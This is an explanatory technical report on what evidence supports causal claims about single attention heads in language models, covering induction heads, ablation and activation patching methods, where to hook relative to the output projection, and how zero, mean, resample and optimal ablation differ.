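# Evidence for causal claims about single attention heads in language models

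## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to say that one causes a behaviour?

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies nearly all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

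Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what such networks compute, often say that one of these heads causes a behaviour, such as repeating a name from the prompt or continuing a pattern. This claim can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may have no bearing on another. Distinguishing these meanings requires some arithmetic, because a head is a handful of matrix multiplications, and anyone making a causal claim has to specify which of them were altered.

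### From tokens to logits

A small example will serve throughout. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3", where the four w's are different common English words. A prompt might be "river lamp stone cloud . river lamp stone", and the correct next token is then w4, "cloud". Each word is a single GPT-2 token, so the prompt has eight positions, and the model predicts the next token at the eighth. Its top prediction was correct for 99.5% of 200 such prompts.

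The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at any layer as the exact sum of the two starting vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers say that a head "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

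Take one head, $h$, and let $x_i$ be the stream at position $i$, as a row of 768 numbers (GPT-2 rescales it slightly before each layer). The head has three matrices that each shrink $x_i$ to 64 numbers. They produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the result to average the values. In the standard formula, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give for whole matrices, this comes to

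$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad z_{h,i} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and "the head attends to w4" means that the weight on w4's position is large. The head activation $z_{h,i}$, or $z_h$ for short, is a vector of 64 numbers equal to the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors.

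The layer then sets its twelve activations end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. This looks as though it blends the heads beyond recovery. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that it does not, if one cuts $W_O$ into one block per head:

$$\text{layer output} = [z_1, z_2, \dots, z_{12}]\, W_O + b = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^h + b .$$

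Their derivation leaves out the bias $b$, a constant vector in GPT-2 that belongs to the layer rather than to any head. The term $z_h W_O^h$ is the projected contribution, the 768 numbers that head $h$ alone adds to the residual stream. Because the sum is exact, it makes sense to speak of one head's share. The individual channels of the finished output don't belong to single heads, since any of the 768 can contain something from all twelve.

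After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Many experiments report the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of its probability and is measured in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. On Huang's copying prompts, GPT-2 small gave w4 an average log-probability of −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%.

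### Induction heads

At position 8 of the example, the current token is w3. A head could help the model predict w4 by finding the earlier w3, at position 3, moving forward one position, and raising the score of the token there. Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this in small models with only attention layers, and named them induction heads.

The step forward takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the stream. The stream at position 4 then holds information about both w3 and w4. The induction head in the later layer computes its key for position 4 partly from the information about w3, so the key matches the query that comes from w3 at position 8. The induction head therefore attends to position 4, and its value and output matrices copy information about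 w4 to position 8 and raise w4's logit. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as this account predicts.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching, and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. Random tokens matter because ordinary word statistics cannot help predict them.

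In practice, researchers often measure only the attention half. The induction score in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) is typical. To compute it, the paper feeds the model the same 1,000 tokens twice and averages, across the second copy, the attention weight from each token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. The score does not include value vectors or output matrices. Omitting them made a measurable difference in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), where a probe of prefix matching alone was worse than a probe of the whole head at identifying the training examples that promote induction.

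### Interfering with a head

To say that a head causes a behaviour is to say that the behaviour would change if the head's activation were different. The direct way to test this is to change the activation. The simplest method is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the head's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, then runs the rest of the model and checks how the output changes. The result can depend a good deal on which replacement is used.

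Activation patching is more selective. It takes an activation from the model's run on one prompt, the donor, and puts it into the run on another, the target. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these prompts source and destination. For the running example, a good donor would be "w1 w2 w3 w5 . w1 w2 w3", which differs from the target in one word and should continue with w5. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes three passes. The model runs on the donor, then on the target, and then on the target again with the one activation swapped. If the head's activation at position 8 encodes which word followed w3, the swap should raise the logit of w5 and lower that of w4.

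The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A donor about the Louvre identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while a donor with the same sentence in Italian identifies the parts that process the language. In the w4/w5 pair, both prompts contain a repetition, so a head that only detects repetition would have nearly the same activation in both, and the patch would not reveal it even if it were important.

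### Effect, specificity and mechanism

"This head causes copying" can mean at least three things. A claim about effect says that removing the head changes the model's output on copying prompts. A claim about specificity adds that the change is limited to copying. A claim about mechanism says that the head performs a named computation, such as induction. Huang's experiment shows that a single set of results can support some of these claims but not others.

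Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn, picked the five whose removal hurt performance most on half of the prompts, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, enough to lower a probability from 44% to about 29%, compared with an average of 0.029 nats for randomly drawn heads. So the effect is real, at least for this prompt format and for activations set to zero.

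The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was weaker. Disabling the same five heads also lowered the log-probability of right answers to small addition problems, and the damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by only 0.139 nats. Roughly 8% of random sets of five heads showed an excess at least that large. When Huang repeated the run with 500 examples per task, the excess shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Some of the apparent effect on copying may therefore come from disabling a part that the model uses for all kinds of tasks.

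Other heads have more specific effects. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) removed the head with the highest induction score in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The model became clearly worse at copying, but its ability to tell real words from impossible letter strings did not change. This is only one comparison task, so the head could still matter for many others.

Huang explicitly declines to say that the five heads "compute induction", with good reason. Three of them are in the first layer, where no earlier head has written anything, so the key at position 4 contains nothing about w3 and the matching step that defines an induction head is impossible. These three heads must help in some other way. They may prepare something that later layers need. One of them could also conceivably just attend four positions back regardless of the words, since the answer is always four positions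 back in this prompt format. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that strongly prefer certain relative positions. Such a head would pass the test for effect on these prompts but would fail Olsson and colleagues' definition as soon as the spacing changed.

### Why attention weights settle none of the three

Looking at where a head attends is not a reliable substitute for intervening on it, although attention maps are easy to make and often look meaningful. Kadem and Zheng describe two challenges to relying on these maps, both from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little.

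Suppose that in the running example a head at position 8 puts a weight of 0.9 on w4. Its activation is then 0.9 times the value vector at position 4, plus the contributions from other positions. The attention weight doesn't determine the value vector or $W_O^h$, and what the head adds to the stream depends on both.

The value vector may be tiny, in which case the head adds almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token with a small value vector when they find no match, so they preferred to plot attention weights scaled by the size of the value vector. Or the head may add something useful that other heads also supply. Saldaña Ulloa's results look like a case of this. The best head in each of the study's eight models had an induction score between 0.87 and 0.98, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. But removing that head had a clear effect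 in only some of the models, and in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or indistinguishable from that of removing one of 24 random heads. Wang instead removed a whole community of heads, including all five known induction heads, and the model lost 94.7% of its in-context copying. The two studies measure copying differently, but overlap in what the heads do would explain both results.

Training can even strengthen an attention pattern without making the model depend more on the heads that show it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This increased induction activity, but when they removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative loss.

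Attention weights are the wrong kind of evidence for whether a head is specific to one behaviour. A weight measured on repeated words gives no information about what the head contributes to an arithmetic prompt, and ablating the head removes that contribution too.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest example of why a head's mechanism can't be inferred from its attention alone. It studies how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Some heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Others attend to the names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so the two groups would look alike on a map of attention weights. The study also found induction heads whose output signals that "John" has occurred before, so a head identified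 as an induction head on random tokens may have a different function in ordinary prose.

Low attention also doesn't prove that something is unimportant. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained on a number-theory problem, the input position with the largest patching effect received less than 1% of the attention in the head reported. One of the two most attended positions was not among the top ten by patching effect. This result concerns the importance of positions rather than heads, but the faulty inference from attention to importance is the same. Attention maps are still a good source of hypotheses, and for an induction head they show half of what the definition requires.

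### Three places to measure

An experiment on a single head can measure the head activation $z_h$, the projected contribution $z_h W_O^h$, or the logits. Researchers already use all three, usually without treating them as a set. This report groups methods by which of the three they measure, but the field has no agreed standard that covers them all.

In the running example, one could replace the activation at position 8 with the one from the w5 prompt, check whether the projected contribution points along the column of $W_U$ for w4, or remove the head and measure how many nats w4 loses. These tests can disagree. Two prompts can give a head different activations whose difference nearly disappears when multiplied by $W_O^h$. A contribution that points along the w4 column can leave the final logits nearly unchanged if later layers offset it. A head that writes nothing in the direction of w4 can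 still be necessary, as the previous-token head is, because a later head cannot find its target without it.

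## What must be removed or replaced to test one head?

To test one head, a researcher has to change that head's activation without changing the other heads in its layer. The researcher therefore has to intervene before the output projection, because each channel of the projected output mixes all the heads.

### Which side of the projection

Take a layer with two heads and a residual stream of two channels, and let each head's activation be a single number. Head 1 has activation 2 and head 2 has activation 1, so $z = (2, 1)$. The blocks of the output projection are $W_O^1 = (1, 1)$ and $W_O^2 = (-1, 2)$, and there is no bias. The projected contributions and their sum are

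$$2\,(1,1) = (2,2), \qquad 1\,(-1,2) = (-1,2), \qquad (2,2) + (-1,2) = (1,4).$$

To remove head 1, the researcher sets the first entry of $z$ to zero. The layer output becomes $(-1, 2)$, which is head 2's contribution. Suppose the researcher instead zeroes the first channel of the output, mistakenly thinking that the first half of the output belongs to the first head. The output becomes $(0, 4)$. Half of that 4 still comes from head 1, and zeroing the channel also removes head 2's contribution of −1. The intervention has removed the vector $(1, 0)$, which neither head contributed.

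In GPT-2 small, the same mistake zeroes 64 of the 768 output channels. This removes what all twelve heads and the bias contribute to those channels, but leaves the intended head's contribution to the other 704.

In GPT-2 small, the array shapes don't reveal the mistake of slicing the projection's output instead of its input, because both have 768 numbers and so both contain a slice numbered for head 5. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) lists dimensions for Llama 3.1-8B that also match, with 32 heads of 128 numbers and a stream of 4,096. In Qwen 3-4B, the 32 heads also fill 4,096 numbers, but the stream has only 2,560, so the slices for the last twelve heads would be beyond the end of the output.

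Huang found this mistake while auditing existing ablation code, then measured its effect on the results. Both versions of the code use a hook, a function that can read or overwrite the numbers passing through one part of a network. The mistaken version attaches the hook to the output of the attention layer, and the correct version attaches it to the input of the output projection. Huang ran both versions on the copying prompts in GPT-2 small and measured how much log-probability the right answer lost for each of the 144 heads.

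The two sets of values were almost uncorrelated (Pearson 0.057, rank 0.110). The five heads with the largest effects under one version included none of the top five under the other. Two sets of five drawn at random from 144 heads would share no head about 84% of the time, so the mistaken code picked heads about as well as random selection would. Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, and found a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared head in the top five.

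For the average head, the two versions differed by 0.067 nats. Huang calls this comparable to the 0.412-nat drop in performance from ablating the five selected heads, but it is only about a sixth as large. It is still more than twice the average drop of 0.029 nats from ablating a random head, so for most heads the error is large relative to the effect being measured. These numbers come from one synthetic task and two closely related models. The rankings might diverge less elsewhere, but the mixing doesn't depend on the task or the model.

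Huang documents the mistake in one piece of code, so it is hard to know how common it is. Several other recent papers explicitly intervene on the correct side, the input to the projection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) names the module whose input it changes in each model family, `c_proj` for GPT-2 and `attention.dense` for Pythia. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) zeroes the chosen heads' columns in that input, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, patches at the same point. If a paper states only that "the head's output" was set to zero, a reader has to check the code, because the phrase could refer to either side of the projection.

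### Checking the hook

Huang wrote tests that run on a small GPT-2 configuration before the experiment. One confirms that the correct hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the projection's input and leaves every other channel unchanged, which rules out an error in numbering the slices. Another confirms that removing the hook restores the model's original output exactly. If a hook were left in place by accident, the measurement of the second head would also include the first head's ablation, and so on through the model.

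The last test runs the mistaken hook and confirms that it changes the logits but not the projection's input. A programmer who checks only whether the logits change can therefore miss the mistake.

The formula for the layer output provides another check, because it implies that zero-ablating head $h$ should change the output by exactly $-z_h W_O^h$, apart from rounding. In the two-head example, the output goes from $(1,4)$ to $(-1,2)$, and the change of $(-2,-2)$ is minus head 1's contribution. Zeroing all the heads at once should leave only the bias. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* follows this rule, keeping the bias in place because it belongs to no head.

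The hook must also specify a token position, because a head has a separate activation at every position. On the copying prompts, the activation that matters is at position 4 for the previous-token head and position 8 for the induction head. A researcher who zeroes the previous-token head only at position 8 will find little or no effect and may wrongly conclude that the head plays no role. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses each head's activation at the last position of the prompt. This works for heads that write the answer there, but it misses contributions from heads at earlier positions that those heads rely on.

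Wessel chose which token positions to patch according to each head's supposed role. The prompts contain examples of three-token patterns in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB), followed by two tokens of a new pattern for the model to complete. Wessel patched the heads thought to recognise the abstract pattern at the third token of each example, and the heads thought to apply it at the final token of the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, there was no third token to patch, so Wessel could not test the first group.

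### What zero, a mean and another prompt each remove

Once the hook is in the right place, the researcher has to decide what to put there. The common choices are zero, the head's average activation over some set of prompts (mean ablation), and the head's activation on another randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation). Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give a useful way to compare them. They split what a head writes on prompt $x$ into a constant part and a part that varies. The output projection is linear, so the same split works for the activation:

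$$z_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x).$$

A head's output on a prompt $x$ can be written as $\mu_h + \delta_h(x)$, where $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over the reference prompts and $\delta_h(x)$ is the deviation from that average on $x$. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. Resample ablation keeps $\mu_h$ but replaces $\delta_h(x)$ with $\delta_h(x')$, the deviation on another prompt $x'$.

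The difference can change which head looks important. Suppose head 1 in the two-head example has activation 2 on this prompt and 1.9 on average, because it does nearly the same thing on every prompt. Head 2 has activation 1 on this prompt and 0 on average. On the other prompt, drawn at random, head 1 has activation 1.8 and head 2 has activation −1.

| What replaces the activation | Layer output with head 1 replaced | Layer output with head 2 replaced |
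|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Zero | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| The mean | (0.9, 3.9) | (2, 2) |
| Another prompt's activation | (0.8, 3.8) | (3, 0) |

Zero-ablating head 1 moves the output a distance of 2.8, compared with 2.2 for head 2. Mean ablation reverses the order, with a distance of 0.14 for head 1 and still 2.2 for head 2. Both results are correct, because head 1 adds a nearly fixed vector, which later layers may rely on, and almost nothing specific to this prompt.

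Some heads in trained models seem to produce nearly the same output whatever the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied a transformer that learns numerical sequences, and replaced the output of its first-layer heads with averages over 1,000 samples. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which is still tiny, and the paper concludes that the output of these heads hardly depends on the input. It cites Neel Nanda's warning that zeroing a head that always adds the same large value could severely damage the model's performance, even though the head doesn't respond to the input.

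Whether the constant part matters depends on the claim. If a head copies w4, its activation must change with w4, so the evidence for copying is in $\delta_h$. If zeroing a head does great damage but replacing its activation with the average does none, this provides no evidence of copying. If the claim is that the model cannot do without the head, the constant part matters too, and zero ablation is a better test.

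The prompts used to compute the average determine how a head's output is split between $\mu_h$ and $\delta_h$. Suppose a head only signals that the prompt contains a repetition. If the average is taken over copying prompts, all of which repeat, the signal is in $\mu_h$ and survives mean ablation. If it is taken over ordinary text, most of the signal is in $\delta_h$, and mean ablation removes it. In their study of the Mary-and-John sentence, Wang and colleagues took their averages from prompts in which no name repeats. Park and colleagues recommend a separate average for each position, over prompts with the same structure. That is simple for Huang's prompts, which are all eight tokens long, but much harder for free-form text.

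Resample ablation avoids averaging and always inserts an activation that the model really produced. A simple way to do it, which *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses, is to run 25 inputs together and shift the activations by one, so that each input gets its neighbour's. But it is a rougher intervention than mean ablation. If the two prompts are independent, the average squared distance between the old activation and the new one is

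$$\text{zero: } \lVert\mu_h\rVert^2 + E\lVert\delta_h\rVert^2, \qquad \text{mean: } E\lVert\delta_h\rVert^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\,E\lVert\delta_h\rVert^2 .$$

On average, resampling a head's output moves it twice the squared distance that mean ablation does, because resampling removes one prompt's deviation from the mean and adds another's. Zero ablation changes the output more than either method only when the squared norm of the mean output, $\lVert\mu_h\rVert^2$, exceeds the average squared deviation, $E\lVert\delta_h\rVert^2$.

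### Damage from the replacement itself

The distance formula does not account for how the later layers react. The head may never have output zero in training, and Huang concedes that some of the measured effect could come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of a computation. Huang did not run mean or resample ablation to check this.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can impair the model. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it into a state that no training text produced. In the running example, an activation resampled from another copying prompt deletes "cloud" and may also promote "window". If the model then answers incorrectly, the researcher can't tell whether losing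 "cloud" or adding "window" caused the error.

Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the head's activation with a fixed vector $a^*$. They choose $a^*$ by gradient descent to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original model's, averaged over the task. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less average damage to the predictions. Zero and mean ablation each use a single fixed vector, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. Resample ablation in effect draws a vector at random, so its average damage is an average over the vectors it might draw, which cannot be lower than the damage done by the best single vector.

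None of these replacements carries information about the individual prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that done by the optimal constant to spoofing. This extra damage was large on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, counting attention heads and MLP layers together, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

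They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with the one from a matching prompt with the names changed, as in a carefully chosen activation patch. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. So zero ablation ranks this model's components quite differently from the other methods.

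That is good evidence that the methods disagree, but weaker evidence that zero ablation is wrong. The methods are judged against counterfactual ablation, which uses a matching prompt with other names and so keeps what such prompts have in common, mostly the constant part of the activation. Mean and resample ablation also keep this part and zero ablation removes it, so the comparison is biased against zero ablation. Li and Janson describe counterfactual ablation as imperfect, since the matching prompt may still contain useful information. Optimal ablation could make a head whose only job is to signal repetition look unimportant, because a constant tuned to a set of copying prompts can encode "this is a copying prompt".

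### How much the choice changes in practice

Published comparisons differ on how much the choice of replacement matters. Separating the head's output into a constant part and a varying part explains much of the difference.

Mean and resample ablation usually give similar results, as one would expect, since both keep the constant part. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that continue sequences such as days or numbers, and estimated how much each of several behaviours contributed to their usefulness. Continuing sequences accounted for 27% of it with mean ablation and 30% with resample ablation, while copying accounted for 8.4% and 6.2% respectively.

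Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) ablated increasing numbers of individual neurons inside attention heads. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in ViT, an image model, and it stayed small in the language model RoBERTa until three quarters of the neurons were ablated. Average activations near zero would explain this, but the result may not extend to whole heads, which are larger units than neurons. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), however, found zero ablation too aggressive, because maintaining performance required keeping more components than with mean ablation.

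The closest agreement between zeroing whole heads in a large model and replacing them with their means comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. To find the heads that Llama 3.1-8B needs for mathematics, they zeroed random subsets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. Zeroing the top five lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 percentage points from 78.5%. Replacing the same heads with their means lowered it by 36.3 points. On a test of plain arithmetic, the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points. The differences between the two methods are within the variation between repeated runs.

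The result shows that the damage isn't specific to zero ablation, but not that the two methods would pick the same heads, because Bair and colleagues used zero ablation to find the five and applied mean ablation only to those. There is also reason to expect the methods to agree on these heads in particular. Two of them account for most of the damage, and an earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A head that passes on a number must write a different output for each number, so most of what it does lies in $\delta_h$, which both methods remove.

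Another head in the same model should give the opposite result. Bair and colleagues found that head 31 in the first layer attends overwhelmingly to the marker that begins every text. No other token precedes that marker, so the residual stream at its position is the same for every prompt, and so is its value vector. A head that attended only to the marker would have the same activation every time, and mean ablation would change nothing. Yet zeroing head 31 took the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 68.3% to zero. Bair and colleagues do not report mean ablation for this head. If it turned out nearly harmless, we should conclude that the model needs a constant that the head supplies, and that the head carries no information about programming.

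Park and colleagues preferred zero ablation because mean ablation worked poorly in a pilot. They were studying which heads matter for mathematical reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the pilot, which used competition problems, they replaced five supposed reasoning heads with their means, and separately did the same to five heads from the model's predecessor. The score fell from about 60 to about 50 in both cases, so the results barely distinguished the two sets. Park and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of building a good average when prompts differ so much in length and content.

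Their explanation may be right, but the pilot results would look the same if the two sets were equally important. The zeroing results are also hard to interpret. On the same competition, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the predecessor's heads lowered it to 53.0. Zeroing a set of heads involved in trivia questions reduced every mathematics and science score to zero, which looks more like general damage to the model than evidence about trivia. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised one score from 40.0 to 53.3. A harsher method will produce larger differences between groups of heads, and some of that increase will come from the method itself. Park and colleagues are careful to treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

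Both of these comparisons involved removing several heads at once, and the effect of removing a set of heads is not the sum of the effects of removing each one. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, zeroing four first-layer heads together lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, a drop of 0.692. Zeroing the same heads one at a time caused drops of 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, which add up to 0.366. Removing a single head can understate its part in a behaviour because the remaining heads can compensate for its loss.

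Running both zero and mean ablation on a head takes little work and is more informative than running either alone. If the two results agree, the choice of replacement did not produce the effect. If zero ablation hurts performance and mean ablation doesn't, the next step is to measure the size of $\mu_h$ relative to $\delta_h$.

### Choosing the donor

In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses a donor prompt $x'$ for the target prompt $x$. Patching changes the head's activation by $\delta_h(x') - \delta_h(x)$, so whatever the two prompts have in common cancels. This lets the researcher predict the new answer in advance, since a patched model can switch to the donor's answer, whereas ablation can only show whether the model gets worse.

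Wessel tested the heads for the ABA and ABB patterns in Gemma 2-2B. The target prompt contained two tokens and no examples, so nothing in it indicated which rule to follow, and the model completed the ABA pattern only 1% of the time. Wessel then took activations from prompts with ten ABA examples and put them into 16 of the model's 208 heads, which raised this to 56%. When the activations came from prompts with ABB examples instead, the model gave the ABB answer 73% of the time, up from 8%. The target prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference in answers must have come from the inserted activations. Because Wessel changed all 16 heads together, the experiment doesn't show what any one of them carries.

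Removing a head (ablation) and restoring it (patching) can also have their largest effects in different layers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, the first layer, while patching it had its largest effect in layer 6. The model may depend on something in the first layer that cannot restore the right answer by itself.

### Heads that share keys and values

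In GPT-2, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. Many newer models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. According to Wessel's figures, each layer of Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so two heads share each set. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B have 32 query heads and 8 sets per layer, so four heads share each set.

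This rules out the value vectors as a place to intervene on one head. Suppose two heads share values of 3 at one position and 1 at another. The first head gives these positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Their activations are

$$0.9 \cdot 3 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 2.8, \qquad 0.2 \cdot 3 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 1.4 .$$

If the researcher sets the first value to zero, the activations drop to 0.1 and 0.8, so the experiment changes both heads. Setting the first head's activation to zero leaves the second at 1.4. The query heads stop sharing once each applies its own attention weights, and each still has its own block of $W_O$ afterwards. Wessel therefore patches each query head's activation just before the projection, the same place as in GPT-2. This point is named `hook_z` in TransformerLens, the library used in that study. TransformerLens also makes a separate copy of the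 shared matrices for each query head, so that heads are numbered the same way in every model.

An intervention there isolates one query head, but a claim about what that head reads may apply to its whole group. Bair and colleagues sometimes found that several heads important for one task, such as arithmetic in Llama 3.2-1B, were in the same group. They suggest that these heads draw on the same stored information in parallel, in which case ablating one would leave that information available to the others. Heads in the same group aren't always interchangeable, though. Heads 29 and 31 in the second layer of Llama 3.1-8B belong to the same group of four, yet zeroing either one alone cut the model's GSM8K score from 78.5% to just over 1%.

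## What does a head's contribution after the output projection show?

At position $i$, a head's projected contribution is

$$c_{h,i} = z_{h,i} W_O^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j W_O^h .$$

The sum on the right splits the contribution by source token. Each position $j$ supplies one vector, $v_j W_O^h$, which is scaled by the attention weight $A_{ij}$. In the running example, a head at position 8 might give a weight of 0.9 to "cloud" at position 4 and 0.1 to "river" at position 1. If the vector from "cloud" has length 2 and the one from "river" has length 30, the two terms have lengths 1.8 and 3, so "river" contributes the longer term despite its smaller attention weight.

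Apart from normalisation and a bias, the value vector is $v_j = x_j W_V^h$, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V^h$ is the head's value matrix. Each term in the head's output is therefore $A_{ij}\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h$. The attention pattern $A$ determines where the head reads, and the value-output map $W_V^h W_O^h$ determines what it writes for a given source vector. Elhage and colleagues call these two operations completely separable, and researchers can test each while holding the other fixed.

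Splitting the contribution by position doesn't quite split it by word. The stream that an induction head reads at position 4 also holds information about "stone", so the term for that position may reflect more than the word "cloud". GPT-2 also adds a bias to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's contribution on every prompt, wherever the head attends. Mean ablation leaves that vector in place.

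### Subtracting the contribution is not a second test

Zeroing $z_h$ changes the layer's output by exactly $-c_h$. Subtracting $c_h$ from the output therefore gives every later layer the same input and produces the same logits, apart from rounding. A researcher who reports both results has one piece of evidence and a check on the code. Likewise, replacing $z_h$ with any $a$ is equivalent to adding $(a - z_h)W_O^h$ to the stream.

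A head can add only some vectors to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 activation numbers, so its contributions lie in a subspace with at most 64 dimensions, while the stream has 768. On average, only a twelfth of a random vector's squared length lies in that subspace, so adding a random vector to the stream tests how the model reacts to something the head could hardly ever write.

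A head's exact share of the sum need not be a meaningful step in the computation. Later layers receive only the total, so if one head wrote an extra vector $u$ and another head in the same layer wrote $-u$, nothing downstream would change. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) examines this problem in transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models kept the factors in orthogonal parts of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated the factors did not have to be divided the same way, because the task constrained only the heads' combined contribution.

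Working after the output projection is useful when a researcher wants to change part of a head's contribution, send the change to a single receiver, or compare the sizes of contributions.

### Changing where a head reads or what it writes

A full activation patch changes both the attention pattern and the values. To change only the values, a researcher records the value vectors $v'_j$ on the donor prompt, runs the target prompt, and combines the donor's values with the target's attention weights. This is value-only patching. Swapping the weights and keeping the target's values gives the matching test of the pattern. Together they account for the full patch, up to an interaction:

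$$\sum_j A'_{ij} v'_j - \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}(v'_j - v_j)}_{\text{values only}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, v_j}_{\text{pattern only}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})(v'_j - v_j)}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The interaction can be large. Suppose there are two source positions and each value is a single number. The target has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 3 and 1, for an activation of 2.8. The donor has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and values of 5 and 1, for an activation of 1.8. The full patch lowers the activation by 1. The value-only patch raises it by 1.8 and the pattern-only patch lowers it by 1.4, which sum to +0.4, so the interaction is −1.4. The full patch can therefore have a small effect even when the value-only and pattern-only patches have large effects of opposite sign.

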